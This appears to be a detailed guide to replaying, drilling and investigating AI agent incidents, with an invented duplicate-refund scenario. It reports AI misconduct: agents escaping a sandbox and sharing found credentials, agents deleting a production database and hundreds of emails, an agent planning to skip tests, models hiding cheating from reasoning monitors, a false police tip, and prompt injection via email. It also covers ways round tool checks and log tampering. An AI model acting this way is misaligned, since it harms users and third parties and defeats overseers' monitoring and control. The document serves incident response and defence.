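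Tool results can change after the original run. If an engineer sends the refund agent the same complaint a week later, the order lookup shows £120 already refunded, so the agent declines the request even though nothing has been fixed.

Memory is harder to restore, because it includes what the agent had lost as well as what it had kept. In one incident in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, a personal assistant condensed its conversation history to save space and lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions. It then deleted more than 200 emails. A rerun that starts with the full instruction would probably never reproduce those deletions.

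Timing also changes the path. A slow reply can trigger a retry, which adds a step. A rerun after the returns window has closed may end in a refusal.

A few clean reruns are weak evidence that a failure is gone. If a failure recurs in half of reruns, and the reruns are independent, the chance that five in a row are clean is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If it recurs in one rerun in five, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so an engineer who closes the ticket if five reruns are all clean will miss the failure about a third of the time.

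One of Wang and colleagues' reconstructions caused harm in one of three runs at first and in 12 of 30 when they repeated it. At the second rate, three runs would all be harmless more than a fifth of the time. They calculate that 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%, and 30 such runs with a rate of about 11%. Anyone who reports that they could not reproduce a failure should therefore always give the number of attempts.

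### Keeping a replay from doing damage

An agent that wrongly paid out money in the original run may do so again in a replay, so the replay needs its own safeguards. The basic ones are invalid credentials, no outbound network access, and data marked as test data.

A dead credential is a key that no real system accepts. The shop gives the agent a key that works only on the dummy payment service, after confirming that the real provider rejects it. Removing the original key from the agent's instructions is not enough if a copy remains in a configuration file or in the agent's memory.

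The network block should sit outside the agent's reach and refuse everything by default, including email. The recorded-results method needs the block too, because any call the shop forgets to replace with a recorded result will run live. The shop should also check what each permitted service can connect to, because an agent may reach the internet through it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had meant the test environment to have no internet access, but agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Telling the agent not to use a shared service is a poor substitute for blocking it. When Wang and colleagues forbade agents to message one another but left a shared message board listed in the configuration, 39 of the 50 agents with a motive to post did so.

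Marked test data makes a leak visible. If the shop reserves a range of order numbers for replays, a reserved number in the real ledger means the isolation has failed, and finance knows which payments to reverse. The agent shouldn't be able to tell from the marks that it is in a test, since that could change its behaviour. A reserved number range is therefore better than a customer called "Test". Wang and colleagues avoided naming any tool after the failure under study for the same reason.

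A monitor under test needs isolation too. According to National Law Review, the US agencies advise assuming that a model's outputs may contain exploits aimed at the monitors. A monitor that can suspend real accounts should not be able to do so while it reads an old trace. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes similar advice from the agencies to use AI systems to attack one's own controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

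### Rebuilding incidents without the trace

Outsiders who have no trace can attempt a live rerun from public reports. Wang and colleagues did this in their ROGUE-AI project, which is probably the largest test so far of whether agent incidents can recur. AI agents gathered 253 reports, and other agents built 108 offline reconstructions of 96 incidents. A model from a different vendor reviewed each reconstruction. Ordinary code then checked the final state of the files, accounts or messages to determine whether harm had occurred.

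Almost every reconstruction had a matched control, a second version that lacked only the cause given in the report. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the cause was a database shared between development and the live site. In the reconstruction, running the software's tests wipes the production records, while in the control the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Without the control, nobody could tell whether the shared database caused the loss or the task would have led to it anyway.

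Across all the reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. This is good evidence that the blamed hazards matter.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 reconstructions, but this headline figure includes 39 that reproduced it only after the main runs. In the main runs, the five models caused the harm at least once in 57 reconstructions (53%), and the difference from the control was statistically clear in only 32. Of the 39 later reproductions, 23 occurred only with older or weaker models. The other 16 occurred in later rounds, when builders could give the agent more turns or restore a product detail. Wang and colleagues made the same changes to the controls, which limits the bias, but adjusting failed reconstructions until they reproduce the harm still tends to raise the total.

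Even a clear result shows only that a hazard can cause the harm in today's agents, not that it did so in the original incident. Public reports seldom give the model version, the instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harmful action, so the builders filled the gaps with neutral defaults. Twelve reconstructions never reproduced the harm, and for seven of them the reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. A company could supply that context from its own trace.

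Wang and colleagues faced the same limit with the Hugging Face incident. The later escape depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, which an offline test could not recreate, so they rebuilt only the first step, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking one another for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In the rebuilt version, 11 of 35 agents that lacked a key they needed posted requests. When the configuration listed a read-only service instead of the board, none of 70 agents posted.

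ROGUE-AI measured what agents did. It has no responders in it, so it can't say how soon a company's staff would have noticed.

### OpenAI's test of its production guardrails

OpenAI did have the traces, and it claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Those guardrails were not active at the time because OpenAI was measuring what its models could do without them, so it supports the claim with several retrospective tests.

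According to OpenAI's evaluations, the systems that screen customers' use of its models for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the models' high-risk outputs in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. OpenAI also ran its auto-review model on recorded runs from the incident. In Codex, the company's coding product, this model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they execute. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

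This is encouraging if it holds up, because one early alert may be enough to stop a run. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, how it chose them, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. "Most of the dangerous actions" could leave out the first one, which matters most for the time to detect. A reviewer that flagged nearly every action would also fit that description.

OpenAI presents another test under the same claim, although this one concerns prevention. After the incident, the company built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. With the production harness and instructions, that tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the lightweight instructions used for research models. This result was again preliminary, and other work suggests that a production harness doesn't always make such a difference. Wang and colleagues ran ten reconstructions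 of destructive actions in two shipped coding products, Codex and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the researchers' own simple harness. Those tasks were very different from ExploitGym, and harm was rare even in the simple harness, so the comparison is only a caution against applying OpenAI's figure to other agents.

Later in the report, OpenAI states that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it doesn't describe the test behind this claim. The company expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its retrospective searches for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use traces from a different incident that nobody had studied while building the monitor.

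A page to on-call staff would not have been enough to resolve the incident. In late June, an alert about related activity reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Unlike replaying a trace through a monitor, a drill can test that decision.

### Replay as a check on a repair

The US agencies advise replaying an incident before restarting an agent for the narrower purpose of checking the strengthened controls. According to National Law Review, the operator should also confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work.

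At the shop, an engineer would first replay the refund trace against the old controls, which should fail. If they catch the split, the replay differs from the original morning in some way, and a pass by the new controls would not show that they work. The engineer then runs the same trace against the new controls and notes when they act. If the repair is a new line in the agent's instructions, the model has to run live many times, and the engineer should compare the new line with a neutral one of the same length. Wang and colleagues made this comparison with warnings placed after tool results, using reconstructions where the models had usually caused harm. With a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 run in 40. With a neutral note of equal length, harm rates across the five models were 83% to 98%.

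Passing this test is necessary, but a rule can easily pass by fitting only the details of the recorded run. Suppose the shop writes a rule that alerts on three refunds to one order within ten seconds. The rule catches the recorded run but misses two refunds of £50, or three spread over an hour.

Each recording exercises one input, so replaying it can't reveal a fault that affects only other inputs. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to their repaired tools, such as changing a comparison or a limit. No test built from their recordings could have caught 110 of these alterations, because the altered code either never ran on the recorded input or made the same decision on it.

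Wang and colleagues tested the problem more directly. With checks on tool use in place, such as spending caps and lists of permitted destinations, their five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs, about 4%. They then wrote variants designed to get around some of these checks. Many of these variants changed only the form of the action, and harm rose to 98 of 352 runs, about 28%. The two rates are not strictly comparable because only some of the reconstructions had variants, but the direction is clear enough, and a control that recognises an action in one form can miss it in another.

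The shop should therefore keep the original trace as a permanent test and add variants with different amounts, intervals and numbers of payments, along with ordinary refunds that should raise no alert. Someone other than the author of the new rule should write the variants, and the author shouldn't see them until the rule is finished.

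## Running the drill from first alert to report

Once the facilitator has a run and a way to replay it, the drill follows a fairly fixed order: brief, start signal, triage, declaration and severity, evidence, containment, reconstruction, decisions on notification and restart, and debrief. Most of this procedure comes from exercises for fires, floods and failed data centres. The advice on choices specific to agents comes from practitioners, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, and reasoning.

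### Roles and the answer key

The facilitator runs the drill and releases the injects, the timekeeper records when each event happens, and the observer notes how the responders reach their decisions. These three may see the answer key, a short document that gives the cause of the failure, the first harmful action and the steps the facilitator expects. The responders may not see it. They are the incident lead, who directs the response; the agent owner, who looks after the agent's settings and behaviour; a security engineer; and a lawyer.

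CISA's *Emergency Services Sector-Specific Tabletop Exercise Program Controller/Evaluator Handbook* (2024) also says that only exercise staff should receive the scenario, and that any player who learns of it beforehand should tell them. Keeping the scenario from players is harder with recorded runs, because the agent owner may have helped find the run and the lawyer may have approved the use of customers' data in it. In either case, a deputy who hasn't seen the trace should take that person's place.

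At a small company, one person can be both timekeeper and observer, but the facilitator shouldn't also keep time. CISA's *CTEP Facilitator Evaluator Handbook* (2020) recommends a separate note-taker even for discussions, so that the facilitator can concentrate on the main issues.

The facilitator should also decide beforehand what counts as success. Hurley passes on advice to measure things such as response time and whether staff escalated the problem to the right people.

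### The brief and the safety rules

Responders use their real tools in a drill, so they need something harmless to use them on. As in a replay, the shop can use a credential that works only on the dummy payment service, but for a drill it should issue that credential through the same system as the live one, with the same owners and approval steps. Revoking it should then take about as long as revoking the live credential. The brief names the drill credential and the channels the drill will use. One engineer stays out of the drill to watch the live agent and restore its access if somebody revokes the wrong key.

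Other rules come from emergency exercises. The *Exercise Plan* template (2025) from Rhode Island's emergency management agency (RIEMA) describes the exercise as a "no-fault learning environment" and gives real emergencies priority. CISA has participants begin and end every message with "This is an exercise", so that nobody who overhears it thinks the emergency is real. In an agent drill, this label should appear only in messages to people that the agent can't read.

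If a real incident begins, anyone can stop the drill with an agreed phrase. CISA uses "real-world emergency", and the exercise director and safety controller then decide whether to pause. Under NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, the director ends the exercise immediately. Ending it is safer for an agent drill, because responders who resume a half-finished drill may confuse its alerts with those from the real incident. The facilitator announces the end in every channel the drill has used and withdraws the simulated alerts. During a drill, staff should also treat any alert without the exercise label as real.

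### Announced or unannounced

In NIST's guide, organisers send written invitations as early as possible and usually hold the last briefing at least a week before the exercise. This advance notice distorts the drill's timings, because an engineer who expects an alert at ten o'clock will acknowledge it within seconds.

An unannounced drill tests whether the page reaches anyone and whether the deputy knows about her role. But it takes people away from real work without warning, and a responder who believes the alert may shut down the live site. The exercise label reduces that danger but makes the drill somewhat less realistic.

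A reasonable compromise is to announce a two-week window, keep the hour and the scenario secret, and tell managers the exact time so they can arrange cover. For a team's first drill, the facilitator should announce the hour too. NIST advises training and a tabletop exercise before any functional exercise. The organisation should track timings from announced and unannounced drills separately, since they measure different things.

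### From the start signal to a declared incident

According to NIST, functional exercises often start with a phone call. A drill on a trace can start with the alert a monitor would have raised, sent through the usual paging system, or with a clerk's query if no monitor would have detected the incident. Only the time after this signal measures the responders' speed. The timekeeper should label the delay before it as taken from the trace or from replaying the trace through a monitor.

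During triage under CoSAI's framework, responders confirm that there is an incident, classify it, identify the affected components and estimate the impact. If the incident involves an agent, they first need to know whether the harm is continuing and which credential the agent is using. SC Media proposes that, for any credential in active use, the organisation should be able to trace the authority behind it from the responsible person to the acting agent within two minutes, though it offers no evidence for that figure. Tracing matters because one agent may pass work to another, and a hurried team may shut out the first while the second keeps making payments.

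The incident lead then declares an incident and sets its severity without waiting to learn the cause. The rate of harm is a better guide to severity than the total, which is usually small at the start. Severity also depends on whether the organisation can undo the harm, since it can ask for money back but can't unsend an email.

If the lead lets the agent continue, the timekeeper should record that decision too, with the reason and a time to review it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that an evaluation need not stop. Responders had already traced a scan of the research network to agents that were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI reports that the agents kept using the service until it failed under the load on 4 July. According to the trade outlet CyberScoop, the company now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes if problems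 are detected and to pause the work automatically if a problem is not resolved.

### Evidence first, or containment?

SC Media lists six things to collect before the system's state changes: the prompt and its context, the tools available to the agent, its actions, the record of delegated authority, its outputs and their effects, and the configuration. CoSAI likewise recommends making forensic copies before containment. But if an agent is paying out money, the loss grows while the copies are being made.

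Responders can often contain an agent and still preserve evidence if they take the steps in the right order. Revoking a payment credential destroys little evidence, so they can do it first. Ending the agent's process may erase its working memory and any queue of unfinished tasks, so they should copy both before shutting it down. They should also record the minute they revoke the credential, because from then on the agent will receive errors and may try something else.

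Saul warns that killing an agent can corrupt the state of downstream systems. If a responder kills the refund agent after it pays a customer but before it marks the order as refunded, the next run may pay the customer again. To avoid this, the team can block new runs and let current ones finish, unless finishing would do more harm.

### Which runs to stop, and how

A refund run may finish in less than a minute, before anybody reads the alert and can stop it. Stopping a single run makes sense only if it is still active and the cause is unique to it. If the cause is a model version, an instruction, a tool or a shared memory, responders should stop every run that uses it. When they don't know the cause, they should assume that other runs share it. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent posted credentials it had found on the message board, where agents in later runs could use them, so ending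 its run would not have removed the danger. Stopping all similar runs also makes customers with valid claims wait for a human.

Responders also have to choose between closing a tool and revoking a credential. Closing the refund tool removes that function from the agent's harness, and the agent can still answer other questions. But the change may not reach every running copy, and an agent that still holds a valid credential may have another route to the payment service. Revoking the credential blocks every route that depends on it, but also cuts off any other system that uses it, such as a website that pays refunds through the agent's account.

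A sensible sequence is to close the tool immediately, find out what else uses the credential, revoke it, and check the payment ledger to confirm that refunds have stopped. Saul also lists switching to a fallback system. He wants the containment decision tree to show what each option would cost the business and who may accept that cost.

### Reconstruction, notification and restart

SC Media recommends reconstructing an incident backwards, from the event that triggered the response to the point where the agent departed from its task. Responders take the same notes on each step as they would for any trace. They don't need the model's internal reasoning, which most systems don't expose. The facilitator later compares their account with the answer key.

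The lawyer can start work on notification before the reconstruction is complete. CoSAI points to separate reporting rules for critical infrastructure, health data, financial firms and personal data, and advises organisations to consult counsel. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation usually has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it, so the timekeeper should note when responders first had grounds to suspect one. The lawyer drafts any notices but sends them only to the facilitator, who plays the regulator and the payment provider.

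CoSAI recommends a phased restart with closer monitoring and leadership approval. OpenAI's experience suggests that, before approving a restart, the incident lead should also list what remains unexplained and ask the first responders to check the list. On 5 July the company took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it also blocked the weaknesses it had found, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to leave each other messages, and they later reached the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

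### A worked example: 40 wrong refunds an hour

In this invented drill, an agent on the shop's US site issues 40 refunds an hour, averaging $90 each. At minute 0 the shop releases a new version that fails to check whether the warehouse system has already refunded a returned item. Every refund from then on is a duplicate, and the shop loses 40 × $90 / 60 = $60 a minute. The facilitator built the scenario from one recorded run in which the agent paid a customer twice, and repeated the pattern in a copy of the ledger.

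Facilitators can deliver an inject at a set time or after responders take a particular action. CISA tells facilitators to withhold information that depends on an action until players have taken that action, and to clarify without coaching. CISA's handbook also assumes that all players receive information at the same time, which suits a discussion. In a drill, each inject should go only to the person who would receive it in reality, so that the drill tests whether responders pass the information on. The two injects below use fields from a Massachusetts template, the *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*.

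| | Inject 1 | Inject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned time | Minute 65 | When a responder asks whether refunds have stopped, or minute 95 at the latest |
| Actual time | Minute 65 | Minute 85 |
| Sender and recipient | Support desk to on-call engineer, by chat | Finance clerk to incident lead, by phone |
| Message | This is an exercise. Three customers say we refunded them twice this morning. This is an exercise. | This is an exercise. Refunds are still going out, the last one a minute ago. This is an exercise. |
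| Expected action | Assume that many runs share the fault and call the incident lead | Revoke the credential |

The timekeeper's sheet records where each time comes from, because people remember times badly.

| Minute | Event | Source of the time | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duplicate refunds begin | Copied ledger | $0 |
| 50 | Hourly check of the accounts pages the on-call engineer | Paging system | $3,000 |
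| 58 | Engineer acknowledges the alert | Paging system | $3,480 |
| 65 | Facilitator releases inject 1 | Timekeeper | $3,900 |
| 70 | Incident lead joins and declares an incident | Incident channel | $4,200 |
| 79 | Incident lead orders a stop to all refund runs | Incident channel | $4,740 |
| 82 | Agent owner closes the refund tool, but refunds continue | Settings log | $4,920 |
| 85 | Lead asks whether refunds have stopped; facilitator releases inject 2 | Timekeeper | $5,100 |
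| 91 | Security engineer revokes the credential and a test refund fails | Credential log | $5,460 |
| 97 | Security engineer finishes copying the agent's memory and shuts it down | System log | $5,460 |
| 240 | Team completes the reconstruction | Timekeeper | $5,460 |

The loss at containment is 91 × $60 = $5,460, or about 61 refunds. A real ledger would contain a whole number of refunds, so its total would differ slightly.

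After the reconstruction, the lawyer drafts notices to the payment provider and to the customers who received two refunds. She finds no sign of a personal data breach and records her reasons. The incident lead refuses to restart the new version and approves the previous one for small refunds only, with a person checking each payment for the first day.

The observer and the timekeeper report four findings:

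- The hourly check took 50 minutes to raise the alert, by which time the shop had lost $3,000, or 55% of the total. The responders could not have affected this part.
- The engineer took eight minutes to acknowledge the alert, at a cost of $480. The stop order came 21 minutes later, after another $1,260. The engineer spent seven of those minutes investigating a single order and five reaching the incident lead, who spent nine finding out who could approve a stop.
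- Containment took another 12 minutes and cost $720. Closing the tool had no effect on copies of the agent that were already running, because they kept their old settings.
- The reconstruction took 149 minutes after containment, mostly because staff had to match refunds to runs by hand.

CISA keeps recommendations out of the evaluators' notes. Managers review the findings afterwards, then assign each repair to a named person with a deadline.

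### The debrief

CISA's handbook calls for a discussion of no more than 30 minutes immediately after the exercise. Exercise staff don't discuss specific problems with the players before this discussion. For real incidents, CoSAI recommends a fuller review within one to two weeks, focused on the system instead of on blame. A drill can follow the same schedule.

Before the facilitator reveals the answer key, each responder uses their own notes to write down what they knew and believed at several fixed moments. The timekeeper's sheet helps settle disagreements about when information arrived. The facilitator then records in a separate column what the reconstruction and the answer key showed.

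Without that separation, people tend to write later knowledge into earlier timeline entries. In his blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison recounts how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected by the attack Hugging Face had just disclosed. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. Labelling the first call "OpenAI contacts its victim" in a timeline would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that OpenAI already knew Hugging Face was its victim.

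For the refund drill, the debrief sheet might look like this:

| Minute | What the responders knew | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | The alert named one order with two refunds | The agent had already paid about 39 duplicates |
| 70 | Three more customers had reported duplicates | Every refund since the release was wrong |
| 82 | The agent owner had closed the tool and believed that refunds would stop | Running copies had kept their old settings |
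| 91 | The credential no longer worked | The new version lacked a check for earlier refunds |

The engineer's response in the first seven minutes was reasonable, judged by the middle column, because the alert named only one order and someone could have clicked twice. The fix is to include the number of affected orders in the alert. The three minutes after the agent owner closed the tool are harder to defend, because everyone on the response could open the ledger and already knew enough to check it, but nobody did until minute 85.

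## What drills show about logs

In the duplicate-refund drill, the team took 149 minutes after containment to work out what the agent had done, even with the agent's owner there to help. If the owner had been on holiday or had left the company, the team would have had only the records. A drill can test whether a team can work out what happened from the records alone.

### The reconstruction test

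Two people who did not build the agent receive the records of one run and answer twelve fixed questions within a time limit, such as an hour. They may search any log the company keeps but may not ask anyone how the agent works. They work separately because a disagreement between them probably means the records don't settle the answer.

These questions and the scoring method are suggestions based partly on published lists of what investigators need, and no standard prescribes either. A question earns one point if both testers give the answer in the facilitator's key within the time limit and cite the log entry that supports it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. For every lost point, the facilitator writes down the missing field.

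The table gives an invented result for one run from the duplicate-refund drill.

| Subject | Question | Fields needed | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | 1. What instructions and messages did the agent receive? | Full instructions and messages, with times | Yes |
| | 2. What did each tool return to it? | Complete tool results, and any documents or memory it loaded | No: the log cuts results at 500 characters |
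| What it did | 3. Which actions did it attempt, in what order? | Tool, arguments, sequence number and outcome, including rejections | Yes |
| | 4. What did it tell people? | Text and recipient of each message | Yes |
| Authority | 5. Which credential did it use for each action? | Agent identity, credential, permission | Yes |
| | 6. Who approved the permission, and who answers for the agent? | Approver, owner, date, conditions | No: the log gives only a service account |
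| Version | 7. Which model, instructions and harness were live? | Version numbers and settings | Yes |
| | 8. What had changed since the previous version? | Time-stamped change log | Yes |
| Outside effects | 9. What did the run change in other systems? | The receiving system's own log | Yes |
| | 10. What state were those systems in before? | Order and payment status before and after | Yes |
| Other runs | 11. Which other runs used the same version, tool or credential? | The same searchable identifiers on every run | Yes |
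| | 12. Which of them caused the same harm? | Run number on every payment | No: the ledger has no run numbers |

The shop scores 9 out of 12. The testers can see that the release dropped the check for earlier refunds and that the warehouse had already paid this customer. But the log cuts off the order lookup just before the refund history, so they can't tell whether the agent received that history and paid anyway. If it did, the payment tool needs a block, but if the agent never received the history, restoring the old check may be enough.

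The missing run numbers explain most of the 149 minutes. The ledger lists the warehouse's refunds and the agent's refunds under the same order numbers, so staff had to separate them by time and amount. The shop can fix this by putting the run number in the reference field of every payment request.

The list of missing fields is more useful than the score. One missing field can lower a company's score by several points, so scores are a poor way to compare companies. The facilitator should count confident wrong answers separately from "can't tell", because in a real incident a wrong answer would lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. One run tests only one path through the agent, but a script can check whether the same fields exist in all 59 runs drawn for the drill. It can't check whether a stranger would understand them.

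### What investigators need

Most of the fields in the table have a counterpart in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors include training data, standing instructions and faults in the harness. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a tool that is down or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling information, such as overlooking an input, and the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the tools.

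Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the harness doesn't show it all the error messages. The shop's harness may likewise have cut the order lookup result before the model read it, or it may have cut it only before saving it. A log for each component would show which happened.

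Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep records of any errors, how the agent gained access, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. These details may not appear in the activity log. For example, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. When the framework was applied to it, public advisories were enough to suggest causes of all three kinds but not to choose between them. Copilot might have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's recorded reasoning and outputs, and the change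 log of Microsoft's defences.

The framework borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields. It is a list of records chosen by reasoning, and the paper includes no test of whether investigators who have all of them find the right cause more often.

### Tracing bad content to its entry point

Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, tested a method on a narrower problem. When an attacker has planted false or malicious content that an agent later reads, an analyst has to find the call in the program's code that first let it in, which they call the compromise entry point. A trace usually doesn't identify this call because it records steps such as planning a search or fetching a page, but not the function that carried them out.

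The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. A user complains that one of its reports contains false information. From the trace, the analyst can rule out that the model made the information up or that it came from tampered web pages, which leaves a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base. But the program has 1,895 calls that could bring in untrusted content, and the trace helps eliminate only 377 of them. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

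Their tool, Origin, works from the program's source code. It follows data from every such call through the program and sorts functions by the information they handle, such as user requests, stored documents or text that goes into a prompt. The analyst starts with a broad query, such as one for all paths from stored documents into the prompt and on to the agent's actions, then picks a start and an end on those paths and asks for the exact route between them.

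In eight staged attacks on five open-source applications, an analyst using Origin found the correct entry point every time. The analyst needed two queries for five of the attacks and four for the other three. The broad queries cut the part of the program's data-flow graph that needed inspection by 64% to 94%. Three existing code analysers succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, even when given the correct start and end points.

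If the program logged the call and its arguments at the entry point, the analyst can identify which of several hundred files to remove from the knowledge base. If it didn't, the analyst can tell the developers exactly where to add the log line, which is a more useful result for a drill than "improve logging".

Cai and colleagues tested the tool themselves on attacks they selected, and did not run a timed comparison against analysts who lacked it. Origin also needs the source code, and developers have to label 2% to 9% of an application's functions. A larger limitation is that it covers only programs whose code fixes the order of the steps, while the refund agent's model chooses each tool during the run. Origin handled a loop of that kind in one test, but only because the entry point and the harmful effect were both outside the loop. For agents like the shop's, a sensible substitute is to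 log which document, page or record each tool returned.

### Logs that people believe they keep

In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says her team has many times asked an organisation for logs, only to be told three days later that it couldn't find them or had never stored them. Some organisations believed they were logging certain events but weren't. Firewall records of connections to AI platforms are often the first to disappear.

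Wityak was talking about employees who use AI tools without approval, she gives no counts, and her firm sells incident response. Still, a survey asking staff which logs they keep would miss the problem she describes, because those organisations would have answered in good faith. In a drill, the facilitator should ask for the actual file and time how long it takes to arrive.

### Gaps that recur

Sometimes nobody can connect an agent's account to a person. The security executive writing in TechRadar recommends an inventory that lists each agent's owner, access and model. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, go further and propose recording approvals in the same log as technical changes, with the name of the person who decided, the reason and any limits. Their example is an invented bank whose mortgage chatbot gives a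 customer bad advice. Its investigators have to search deployment logs, configuration files and email threads to work out which version was live and how it was approved. SANS, a security-training institute, suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. This check is quick and fits easily into a drill.

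Shortening tool results saves space but may remove the only evidence of what the agent knew. In Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, agents often read a result that showed the hazard and never mentioned it. If a log kept the agent's own words but cut the result short, those agents would seem to have been honestly unaware of the hazard.

A change to an agent's settings can cause an incident on its own. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from May 2025 in which a change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. Without a dated copy of the instructions, an investigator might look for the fault in the model. Memory is harder to record because the agent keeps rewriting it, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems may not support investigations well enough. The shop should save what the agent loaded at the start of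 each run and label every later change with the run that made it, so that it can find all the runs that loaded a bad entry.

When systems' clocks disagree, their logs can show events in the wrong order. In the original £120 refund, the payment tool rejected the full amount at 09:14:11 and made the first £50 payment at 09:14:19. If the payment provider's clock is ten seconds slow, its ledger puts that payment at 09:14:09, before the rejection. The agent then appears to have paid £50 and tried to add £120, which looks like an ordinary double payment. All systems should set their clocks from the same source. The trace should also store the provider's transaction number, so that the order of events doesn't depend on clocks alone. In a drill, an engineer can check the clocks by sending one test payment through every system and comparing the times.

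An agent that can write to its own log may be able to change it. Ojewale and colleagues propose a chain of hashes to make such changes visible. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. Each log entry includes a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the rejection at 09:14:11, the stored hash no longer matches the entry's content.

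With a plain chain, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, and deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. The operator therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the agent can't reach. Ojewale and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection. A chain also can't show events that the software never logged, so investigators still have to compare the trace with the receiving system's records.

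SANS asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody tampered with its evidence, or could only report that it found no sign of tampering. A facilitator can test this by copying the log, then editing one entry in the copy and deleting its last ten. The integrity check should flag both changes. An engineer should also try to write to the log with the agent's drill credential, and the system should refuse.

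Finally, a vendor may hold some of the evidence. TechRadar's writer points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems in which it acted. Outsiders may have little power to obtain the vendor's records. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter in which the US congressman complained that Anthropic had not released logs he had requested about its models' security incidents. This is only his account, but it is a reason not to rely on a vendor's goodwill. A customer's contract should specify which records the vendor will hand over, how quickly, and whether it will suspend deletion on request. During a drill, the customer can send the vendor a real request and time the reply.

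### Why recorded reasoning doesn't prove the cause

None of the twelve questions is about why the agent acted, because records alone rarely settle that. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail of their own design can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping when the vendor provides it, because a responder who finds an agent's plan there knows where to look next. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests.

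Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. They cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. Reasoning with no suspicious passages is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

In the £120 refund, the agent wrote at 09:14:15, before the first payment, that smaller payments would go through. The log doesn't show whether this idea came from the wording of the rejection, the customer's message or the agent's instructions. The responders should record any suspected source as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the agent with that text changed.

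### How long the evidence has to last

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where a spam filter caught it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives the same dates, but the discovery date in both articles comes from a police statement about what Anthropic had said, so neither article independently confirms it.

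A log kept for 30 days would have expired on 17 August, six weeks before anyone looked for the run. That retention period is realistic, since Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. The longer period doesn't help if the log expires before the violation is detected. These terms apply to customers' data, but the false tip came from one of Anthropic's own tests. The company still had enough evidence to quote the tip.

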